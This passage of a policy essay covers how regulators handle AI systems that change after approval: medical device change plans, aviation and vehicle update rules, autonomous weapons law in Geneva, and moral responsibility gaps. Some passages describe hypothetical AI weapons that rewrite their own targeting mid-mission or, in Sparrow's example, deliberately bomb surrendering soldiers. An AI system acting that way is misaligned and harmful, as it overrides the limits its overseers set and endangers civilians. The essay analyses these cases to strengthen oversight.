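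Small changes can also add up. If a system were updated monthly and every update raised the rate of wrong refusals by half a percentage point, each update might look like routine maintenance, but the rate would be six points higher after a year. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. A provider can avoid much of the problem by comparing every new version with the version first assessed, as well as with last month's.

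### Change plans for medical devices in the US

In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new decision from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, removes that requirement for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan. The FDA must have authorised the plan together with the device, and the device must keep its intended use.

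The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and the FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologists' queue, with nobody checking the order:

| Part of the plan | What it contains | For the X-ray software |
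|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | each planned change, how often it happens, whether software or people install it, and whether it is the same everywhere | retraining on new X-rays from the same types of machine |
| Modification protocol | how the company collects data, retrains, tests against set pass marks and releases the update | a minimum sensitivity, a maximum rate of false alarms, and a rule for rejecting updates |
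| Impact assessment | the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | faster treatment, with a risk that the software gets worse for children |

The guidance covers updates that software installs by itself, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, but the agency says only that it will consider plans for them. It notes that these updates add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit what the updates may change. It also recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a plan to let a model learn whatever turns out to be useful would not fit.

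An authorised plan ties each change to a way of testing it. In one of the guidance's hypothetical cases, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. It needs a new submission even though the plan allowed the retraining. In another case, software that detects when intensive-care patients become unstable turns out, after retraining, to be able to predict it. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can have such devices seized.

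Manufacturers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, under Section 515C they must compare the new device with the version from before any changes made under the plan. Otherwise, a series of planned changes could gradually lower the standard for every later device. A changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

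Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers found plans for only 43 of them, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. They consider this a possible missed opportunity and think manufacturers face barriers that nobody has yet identified. The late arrival of the FDA's final guidance, in December 2024, may be part of the reason. A plan also requires a company to design tests for changes it may never make.

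A system with a change plan doesn't necessarily learn in operation. The plan can instead give developers advance permission for periodic releases. *AEGIS* describes AI devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation. One of them is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its developers updated it under a change plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, using test data from patients not in the training data. The developers also compared it with the previous version in subgroups of patients before releasing it.

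### A floor on sensitivity

Suppose the original X-ray software finds 940 of 1,000 collapsed lungs in a test set, a sensitivity of 94%, and the plan sets a floor of 90%. Accepting every update that finds at least 900 would be too generous. An update whose true sensitivity was exactly 90% would pass about half the time, and many worse ones would get through by luck. The manufacturer can set a higher pass mark:

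pass mark = 0.90 + 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.916

The square root measures how much the result varies by chance, and the factor 1.645 keeps an inadequate update from passing by luck more than about 5% of the time. An update must therefore find at least 916 of the 1,000. This rule also rejects some acceptable updates, and one with a true sensitivity of 92% would fail about 30% of the time. If an update fails, the software keeps the old version.

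A floor on sensitivity isn't enough by itself, because software that flagged every X-ray would have a sensitivity of 100%. The plan also needs a ceiling on false alarms. It needs separate sensitivity floors for different groups of patients too. If 50 of the 1,000 X-rays come from children, and an update finds 25 of those cases where the original found 47, the total falls only from 940 to 918. The update would pass the overall floor even though it misses half the cases in children.

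If the plan allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, sensitivity could fall from 94% to 84% after ten updates. The FDA's intensive-care example prevents this by applying the margin to a comparison between each new version and the original device.

Frequent automatic updates would need a stricter pass mark and fresh test cases, as any repeated acceptance test does. A hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day and finds a collapsed lung in one in 50 would need 250 days to gather 1,000 examples. Gathering that many every week would take 36 hospitals of this kind, and radiologists would have to confirm every diagnosis. The supply of test cases may therefore limit how often a medical system can safely update itself.

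### Aircraft and road vehicles

Aviation comes closest to forbidding learning in operation. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published concept papers on assuring machine learning, including guidance for "Level 1 & 2" applications, which assist people or work alongside them. The papers deal with models that developers train beforehand and freeze for approval.

In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* calls this a first step. The proposal covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left reinforcement learning for later.

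These categories describe how a model learns, not when it learns. Engineers can train a model by reinforcement and freeze it before its first flight, while the learning tractor could update its obstacle detector by supervised learning after every trip. But the guidance is written for frozen models, so a system that keeps learning in flight appears to have no route to approval yet. Even for updates that people release, EASA warned in a 2026 paper that AI systems may be sensitive to model changes, which makes assurance over the whole life cycle important.

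Aviation loses relatively little through this caution. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air if it has learned something wrong, and a manufacturer can instead collect data from the whole fleet, retrain the model on the ground and release a tested version to every aircraft.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires approval of both a road vehicle and the manufacturer's process for updating its software. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, testing, recording and delivering updates. For each update, the manufacturer must assess whether the change affects anything an authority has approved, such as the steering or brakes. If so, it may have to get the approval extended or obtain a new one. The vehicle must also remain safe if an update fails to install.

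An identification number links the approved functions to the software versions that run them. This works only if people know which software belongs to each number. If 10,000 cars left the factory with the same number and each then adjusted its own braking, the number would soon refer to 10,000 different programs. An authority could instead use the number for the original software, the learning rule and its limits, but an inspector would then have to check that each car had stayed within those limits.

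A UN working group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles. In June 2026 the group limited its draft to driving functions and added risks that arise over a system's life cycle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group then got another year and is to submit a formal document in June 2027, according to a July report on the same site. Until then, manufacturers have to work with rules designed for separate releases.

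### The three answers applied to the tractor

In the EU, machinery law rather than the main part of the AI Act would probably decide when the learning tractor needs a new assessment. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will define substantial modification much as the EU's general guide to product rules does. CERRE's rule of thumb, based on that guide, is that a change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so requires new protective measures. The Machinery Regulation also requires an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning.

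If the authority forbids learning in operation, the tractor keeps its threshold of 0.30 until the manufacturer releases a new version. The test evidence remains valid, but the needless stops continue.

If it approves a range, the manufacturer can use the tested cap of 0.40, and only a higher cap would require a new assessment. The yard gets most of the benefit of learning, and inspectors only have to check that the cap works.

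If the authority approves only the learning process, it examines the two step sizes and then watches the near misses. In the earlier example with steps of 0.001 and 0.05, near misses would rise from 3 a month to between 13 and 14 for a fleet making 30,000 trips a month. Suppose the tractors must stop after eight near misses in a month. At the original rate, they would stop by chance in about 1% of months, and at the higher rate in about 96%.

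Monitoring would therefore probably catch the problem, but only after eight people or objects had been close to a moving tractor that did not brake. Monitoring deaths would work much less well, because they are too rare to reveal a trend in time. Monitoring could also miss a growing danger to newcomers if experienced workers had learned to keep clear of the tractor.

Approving a range is the best choice for this tractor, because only one number changes and engineers can test its limit. The manufacturer should also monitor near misses, since rules on substantial modification apply to changes in the product and do not always cover changes in its surroundings. The fixed tractor's failures in the November fog, for example, would not have triggered a new approval. For a system with billions of changing parameters and no testable limit on what they can do, an authority would have to choose between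 periodic release and monitoring, and it should choose periodic release where errors can kill.

### Does strict approval preserve known faults?

Critics of strict approval argue that it protects people from new errors but leaves them exposed to existing ones that an update could fix. The white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* warns that without good change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. CERRE worries that a broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems.

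Waiting for approval can do considerable harm. Suppose an update would raise the X-ray software's sensitivity from 94% to 96%, and approval takes six months. A hospital that sees four collapsed lungs a day would see about 720 in that time, and the old version would miss about 14 more of them than the updated one.

However, the manufacturer knows about the old fault before it knows whether the update is better. If four updates out of five raised sensitivity by two points and the fifth lowered it by ten, installing all of them untested would change it on average by

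0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 points

Testing lets the manufacturer keep the good updates and reject the bad one. The objection is therefore a reason to make reviews faster, but little reason to let systems change without review. Reviewers also don't have to start over each time. Under the EU's product guide, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect.

Change plans remove the delay for improvements that a manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining on more data. They are much less useful for a fault that nobody expected, because the repair won't be in the plan. Until the repair is ready, people can restrict how they use the system. If the X-ray software is found to miss collapsed lungs in children, radiologists can go back to reading children's X-rays in order of arrival while the manufacturer tests a repair.

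The AI Act could make such repairs unnecessarily slow, because a change can be substantial if it "affects" compliance, and the definition doesn't require the effect to be harmful. Regulators should interpret the word in line with the product guide, where the test is whether a change creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A repair that only reduces the risk could then count as maintenance, if the manufacturer has test results showing that it does nothing else.

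## Autonomous weapons and the duty to foresee effects

A hospital that uses approved X-ray software can largely rely on the regulator's judgement that it works, but a commander with an approved weapon has to do more. The law of war (international humanitarian law) requires many governments to check new weapons before adopting them, and it also requires the people who plan and decide on an attack to judge what that particular attack will do. When a weapon picks its own targets after launch, they must judge this before anyone knows which targets it will pick.

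### Rules about what people expect

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, contains the main rules on attacks:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, such as tanks and ammunition stores.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if the harm they should expect to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
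- **Precaution:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts the basic rules as customary law, which binds all states.

Whether an attack is lawful depends mainly on what people could expect beforehand. If a commander carefully estimates the likely effects and a bus then unexpectedly turns into the street, the commander hasn't broken the proportionality rule. Firing blindly into a town is unlawful even if the shell harms no one.

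### The argument from unpredictability

From these rules, opponents of unpredictable weapons argue as follows:

1. Nobody may launch an attack without judging its likely effects on civilians.
2. That judgement requires knowing well enough what the weapon will do.
3. If a weapon is too unpredictable, nobody can know this.
4. Nobody may therefore use such a weapon, even if a particular attack happens to harm no civilians.

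Few governments would reject this in principle. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that no one may use a weapon, autonomous or not, that cannot comply with the law of war. The disagreement is about the second premise, because "what the weapon will do" could mean each of its actions or only their overall effects.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that it is enough to foresee a weapon's effects, and artillery is an example that supports their view. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point. If they scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, about 94% land within 100 metres and 99.8% within 150. The gunner can't predict where any one shell will land but can still judge the danger to a farmhouse 150 metres from the aim point.

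For an autonomous weapon, the same judgement requires more information about the place. Imagine a drone that searches an area for tanks. In tests it attacked 95% of the tanks it came across and 1% of the civilian vehicles. Its commander can expect these results:

| | Desert | Main road |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks in the area | 20 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles in the area | 10 | 300 |
| Tanks attacked | 19 | 1.9 |
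| Civilian vehicles attacked | 0.1 | 3 |

The drone has the same error rates in both places, but on the road about six in ten of the vehicles it attacked would be civilian.

The estimate also goes out of date. Suppose the commander has checked that the desert contains no civilians, and a civilian car enters the area every three hours on average. After 20 minutes there is a 10% chance that at least one has arrived. After nine hours, which is how long Israel's Harpy drone can circle, the chance is 95%.

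The comparison with artillery is weakest for repeated errors. Shells scatter more or less independently, but if a hundred drones run the same software and it mistakes a school bus with a roof rack for a rocket launcher, all hundred will probably make that mistake. A commander who knows only that the error rate is 1% doesn't know whether the drones would mistakenly hit empty lorries or full buses, and so can't judge whether an attack would be proportionate.

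The duty to call off an unlawful attack is also hard to meet with a weapon that is off the loop, since nobody can call it off. The law permits artillery even though gunners can't recall a shell, but a shell is in the air for perhaps a minute, during which little changes on the ground. How long a weapon may lawfully operate alone should therefore depend on how fast the situation around it can change.

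The defenders are right that the law doesn't require anyone to foresee each action, but their reply works only if commanders limit where, when and against what the weapon operates. If the tank drone may make only two attacks, within 20 minutes and in four square kilometres of desert, its commander can cap the harm without predicting which tank it will choose. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining limits on the weapon, control over the environment and human supervision.

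### The Red Cross position

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, has called on states to expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

Requiring an explanation goes beyond the argument above, because a neural network's error rate can be well measured even when nobody can explain its errors. But a commander needs more than the error rate, because battlefields differ from test ranges. Some explanation of what a weapon reacts to is therefore part of the evidence for the prediction. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow also had good test results, and only an explanation of how it worked showed that it would fail elsewhere.

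In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank is always military, while a school becomes a lawful target only while soldiers are using it for fighting. A sensor can often recognise a tank, but it can't easily detect whether the soldiers have left the school. The Associated Press' *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) reported that a joint appeal by the UN and the Red Cross that month did not call for a blanket ban.

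### The Geneva draft of December 2025

States discuss these proposals in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted non-binding "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

The 18 December draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Because the definition says "can", a weapon that is able to work alone counts even if someone supervises it. It also counts if an operator has set the parameters of the target beforehand, for example by telling a drone to look for tanks.

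The draft's main provision on predictability bans using such a weapon when, in the given circumstances, the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the degree that the law of war requires. The draft thus adopts the defenders' view that the duty is to foresee effects. Because the ban depends on the circumstances, the tank drone could be lawful in the desert but unlawful on the main road.

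Grammatically, "cannot be anticipated and limited" could mean that the ban applies only when people can neither anticipate nor limit a weapon's effects. It would then not cover a weapon whose effects people can foresee but not limit. The law of war already forbids attacks whose effects attackers can't limit as that law requires, so the ban should apply when people can't anticipate a weapon's effects or can't limit them.

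The ban sets no standard for how accurately effects must be anticipated. It refers back to existing law, so governments that disagree about what the law requires today would disagree about the ban in the same way. A separate, more practical paragraph recommends restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

Another recommendation is that states should ensure a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Mission parameters include the search area, the time limit and the permitted targets. They differ from the model's parameters, which determine what the weapon recognises as a permitted target. A drone ordered to attack tanks could learn during its flight that tanks sometimes look like lorries with tarpaulins. It would then attack different objects, even though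 its mission parameters had not changed.

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in an online consultation in January objected to the word "significantly" and to the wording on machine learning. Their objections were reasonable, because changes too small to count as significant can still add up. Elsewhere, the draft partly fills this gap by recommending a new legal review after modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets. The recommendation doesn't specify who must make the modifications, so it should also cover changes that the weapon makes to itself.

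### What changed by September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, after officially stopping the clock on the 4th. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) called the agreement among the convention's 128 parties a positive signal at a time of deep divisions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down", mainly at the insistence of Russia and the United States.

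Some of the changes came only in the last two days. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, contains the chair's explanation of several of them. The main differences between the December draft and the September text are:

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the weapon | "functionally integrated" | "operating together" |
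| Ability | can identify, select and engage a target | capable of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Changes to mission parameters | none that are "significant" without a person | none that are "material" (draft of 3 September) |
| Knowledge of the weapon | people in charge understand its capabilities and effects | its use and effects "can be understood" |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | states refrain from it, with exceptions | deleted |
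| Ethical considerations | due regard for them | deleted |

The chair considered "material" clearer than "substantially", which an intermediate draft had used. A change can sensibly be read as material if it could have altered the commander's decision to launch. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day that the clause does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a person authorised earlier.

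Human Rights Watch also reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed from the final text. Participants in the January consultation had complained that the December draft lacked earlier language on predictability and reliability, so negotiators had restored such words and then removed them again. The duty to judge effects comes from the proportionality rule, not the Geneva text, so the deletion doesn't make unpredictable weapons lawful. But it leaves states without an agreed basis for a testing standard.

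The new definition raises the question of how much of a military network counts as the weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without that data, so the station wasn't functionally integrated, but the two may well be "operating together". A modern network can combine different sensors, programs and weapons for each attack, so it may be impossible to determine the combination in advance. Ten sensors, five analysis programs and eight weapons allow 400 combinations of one of each, and testing a few would provide only weak evidence about the rest.

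The chair also recorded that the group understood a "specific group of targets" to mean one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which tanks to attack, the weapon falls within the definition. This distinction is hard to apply when targets move. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have since scattered, it is uncertain whether the swarm may seek them out one by one, and it might attack tanks that nobody selected.

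### Reviewing a weapon that keeps learning

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. Under the December draft, states "should" carry out these reviews. By the last day of the September session, "should" had become "must", but Türkiye, which hasn't joined the protocol, insisted that the paragraph binds each state only to the extent of its existing obligations.

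A reviewer can't answer the question about an autonomous weapon's effects by reading a manual and has to rely on tests. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim that the tank drone attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles would take 3,000 encounters with such vehicles and no mistaken attack. Much of this testing would probably happen in simulation, which the December draft recommends if the simulation is realistic. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, objects that simulation gives an indication of effects only for simpler, deterministic weapons. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) argues from experience with driverless cars that real-world testing is essential for finding hidden faults.

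If the drone learns after its review, the results describe a version no longer in use. Article 36 covers "new" weapons without defining when a changed weapon becomes new. The most sensible test is whether the reviewer's findings still hold, and regulators should apply the same test to a changed medical device. A drone that updated its target recognition every week would need another 3,000 test encounters each week.

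War also makes learning less reliable than it is in a freight yard. A drone that destroys itself in the attack can't learn from the result, and a burning lorry filmed from above may go into the training data as a successful hit even if it was civilian. The enemy also has good reason to corrupt the data, for instance by placing decoys where civilians drive.

Militaries have good reasons to update weapons frequently, since a drone that can't recognise the enemy's new camouflage is useless and may make more mistakes. Periodic releases, with retraining and testing done away from the front, meet much of that need. A weapon that changes itself in flight could pass a review if separate, verified software enforced limits on the area, time and number of attacks, and if the reviewers judged the worst result within those limits acceptable. Such limits might be enough for an anti-ship weapon in an empty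 stretch of sea, but they wouldn't be enough in a town, where one wrong attack can kill dozens of people.

### When commanders are criminally responsible

A commander who neglects a precaution in an attack violates the law of war, but a conviction for a war crime usually requires proof of what the commander knew or intended.

Commanders are responsible for attacks they order or launch. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime if the person launches it intentionally, knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. For attacks on civilians, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, could be enough, but that negligence could not.

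Commanders can also be responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court requires that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This applies to a commander whose drone crews deliberately hunt civilians. It doesn't apply to a drone's own errors, because a drone has no intent and so can't commit a crime.

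A commander who launches the tank drone after reading its test results and the traffic count for the main road knows to expect three civilian vehicles for every two tanks, so a prosecutor has a strong case. A commander who never asked for the test results has also acted unlawfully, by failing to take precautions, but is much harder to convict. Greater unpredictability makes it clearer that nobody should use a weapon, but also makes it harder to prove that a commander who used it knew what would happen.

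Learning in operation would make this worse. If a drone with fixed software attacks a school bus, every commander who hears about it knows that other drones with the same software may do it again. If each drone learns separately, a defence lawyer could argue that a commander had no reason to expect the same error from a different drone.

In the UN *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) warned that deploying such weapons may be unacceptable because no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised. Human Rights Watch points out that states have a duty to prosecute serious violations of the law of war, but can't fulfil it if no person's conduct meets the definition of a crime. The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubted that anyone is morally to blame in such cases, but that is a separate question. The December draft calls for a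 responsible chain of command and for training in each weapon's limits. Armies could go further and require a named officer to sign the test results and the limits on place and time before each mission, which would make it hard for that officer to claim not to have known the risk.

### Harpy, Kargu-2 and V2U

Public accounts of autonomous weapons in use often mix what a weapon can do with what it did on a particular day. The evidence differs greatly among the three best-known examples.

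Since the early 1990s, the Harpy has been able to find and attack radar transmitters without an operator choosing the individual target. This ability is well documented, but people dispute whether to call the Harpy an autonomous weapon. Just Security calls it "arguably" one under the Pentagon's definition. It also seems to fit the Geneva definition as the chair explained it, since its operators choose a category of target and the drone picks the transmitter. Its actions are fairly easy to foresee because it reacts to a kind of signal, but its effects are harder to foresee because the signal does not show whether the radar stands in a field or on a hospital roof.

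The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council on the civil war in Libya said that forces allied with the Libyan government had used such drones against supply convoys and retreating fighters, and that the drones didn't need a data connection to their operator to attack. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator is meant to carry out its strike missions. The fact that the drone didn't need a connection shows what it could do, but not which mode the crews used or whether the software chose any of the people it attacked.

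Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence says it is autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control. Ukraine has had the chance to examine captured drones, but it is also a party to the war. Even a complete examination of the software would not show how often Russian crews let the drone select its own targets.

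Jamming gives both sides a reason to build drones that can attack without an operator's approval, because a drone that needs approval becomes useless when it loses contact. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators selected groups of targets on their screens, but the drones' software allowed them to continue after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate. So whether a person was in the loop for a particular strike could depend on whether the radio link held.

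### The review conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, supported negotiating binding rules. The parties decide by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough when the convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the third day, called on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

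Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law is sufficient. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia's delegate had argued at a preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide on its own forms of human control. Austria replied that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

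*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "including prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

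The expert group now has a mandate to elaborate an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The critics seem more accurate about binding rules, because any one party can still block them in 2028. The outcome for predictability depends largely on whether the group restores the words it deleted in September.

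### Policy in Washington and Beijing

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard the United States has deliberately left flexible. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive also calls for new testing when a system changes, so the Pentagon would struggle to field a weapon that freely rewrites its own target recognition.

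In June 2026 a White House memorandum on speeding up military AI ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in September, and as of early December no revised version appears to be public. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by October 2027.

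Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would codify the review process and the standard of human judgement. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Systems would have to allow supervision and keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records could settle disputes like the one over the Kargu-2, at least for American weapons. But the draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

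The United States and China discussed military AI when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks contained such an agreement. Without a text, it is unclear whether "involved" would require a person to approve each target or only to launch the weapon.

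## Whether anyone is morally responsible

Courts need proof of what a commander knew or intended before they convict, but people also ask whether it would be fair to blame anyone, with or without a trial. Some philosophers think that machines will cause harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. They call this a responsibility gap, because someone should answer for the harm but no person meets the conditions for being responsible.

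Two accidents in the freight yard help test the idea. The fixed tractor brakes when its detector's score reaches 0.30. One wet morning, a worker is kneeling in a reflective rain cape. The detector gives the worker a score of 0.10, so the tractor drives on and breaks the worker's leg. The software had this fault at release, but nobody knew because the tests included no such cape.

The learning tractor left the factory with the same threshold and no cap on it. After 100 needless stops, it has raised the threshold to 0.40, a value nobody at the manufacturer or in the yard chose. When a crouching worker then scores 0.35, the tractor hits the worker, although it would have braked for that score on its first day.

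### The argument for a gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the usual division of responsibility for machines. The operator answers for what a machine does while it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for defects. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. When nobody has enough control, nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, society simply bears the loss. The argument about learning machines goes like this:

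1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have control over it.
2. A machine that learns in operation changes the rules by which it acts, in response to events that its maker and operator can't predict.
3. They can therefore lack knowledge of its later behaviour and control over it.
4. Nobody else has that knowledge and control either.
5. For some of the harm such machines do, it would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

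In one of Matthias's examples, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and they miss an important meeting. In another, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make errors, so their makers can't remove every error in advance.

Matthias adds that society can't do without such machines, so it must either live with the gap or find a new way to deal with it. That overstates the need for them. Lifts may need to adapt within days when a conference fills one floor, but periodic releases would probably have been enough for the tractor.

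### What depends on learning in operation

The requirement of knowledge and control applies to every machine. Only machines that learn in operation change their rules, but people can also lack knowledge and control of a fixed machine. Matthias describes neural networks in general as black boxes, and one of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, could well be fixed. *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans* gives a similar case, in which a doctor receives a cancer diagnosis without knowing how the software reached it or how anyone could have prevented a mistake.

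Matthias argues that people can at least examine a fixed network by testing it, but not one that keeps changing. However, tests find only the faults they cover. The manufacturer of the fixed tractor did not know about the problem with reflective capes, even though the software never changed.

Engineers at the learning tractor's manufacturer wrote the rule that raises its threshold, so they could have calculated that the threshold would reach 0.40. A test at that setting with crouching workers would have revealed the danger. In this pair of cases, it is therefore easier to blame someone for the learning tractor than for the fixed one. If the fixed tractor's tests were thorough, its manufacturer is like a driver in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* who has the car checked regularly and is blameless when a wheel unforeseeably comes off.

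The argument is stronger for a tractor that rewrites its whole obstacle detector after every trip, because no engineer could do a similar calculation. But the manufacturer would still know that it couldn't predict what the tractor would do. Much of the debate is about whether this knowledge is enough to make someone responsible.

### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a drone with advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe enemies that respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. Because some accidents in war are nobody's fault, he objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible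 to find a responsible person. He considers three candidates for who might be responsible.

Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible if they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, because whoever deploys it then accepts the risk. He also argues that the more a weapon learns and chooses for itself, the less its programmers control it, and he compares them to parents whose children have left home. But parents answer for a three-year-old, and they stop answering for grown children because those children can answer for themselves. Sparrow denies that the weapon can. Disclosure doesn't create a responsibility gap either, since it moves responsibility to whoever deploys the weapon.

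The commander is harder to rule out. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unreliable, the officer who orders its use is responsible, as with artillery shells that land off target. It becomes unfair to blame the officer only when machines are "really choosing their own targets", and Sparrow concedes that the nature of this freedom remains "somewhat mysterious". His argument therefore requires a machine whose decisions are its own in a sense that means they cannot be attributed to the person who deployed it, and unpredictability alone is not enough for that. Reaching a threshold of 0.40 by adding up needless stops is not a decision of that kind, so his argument gives no reason to excuse the people behind either tractor.

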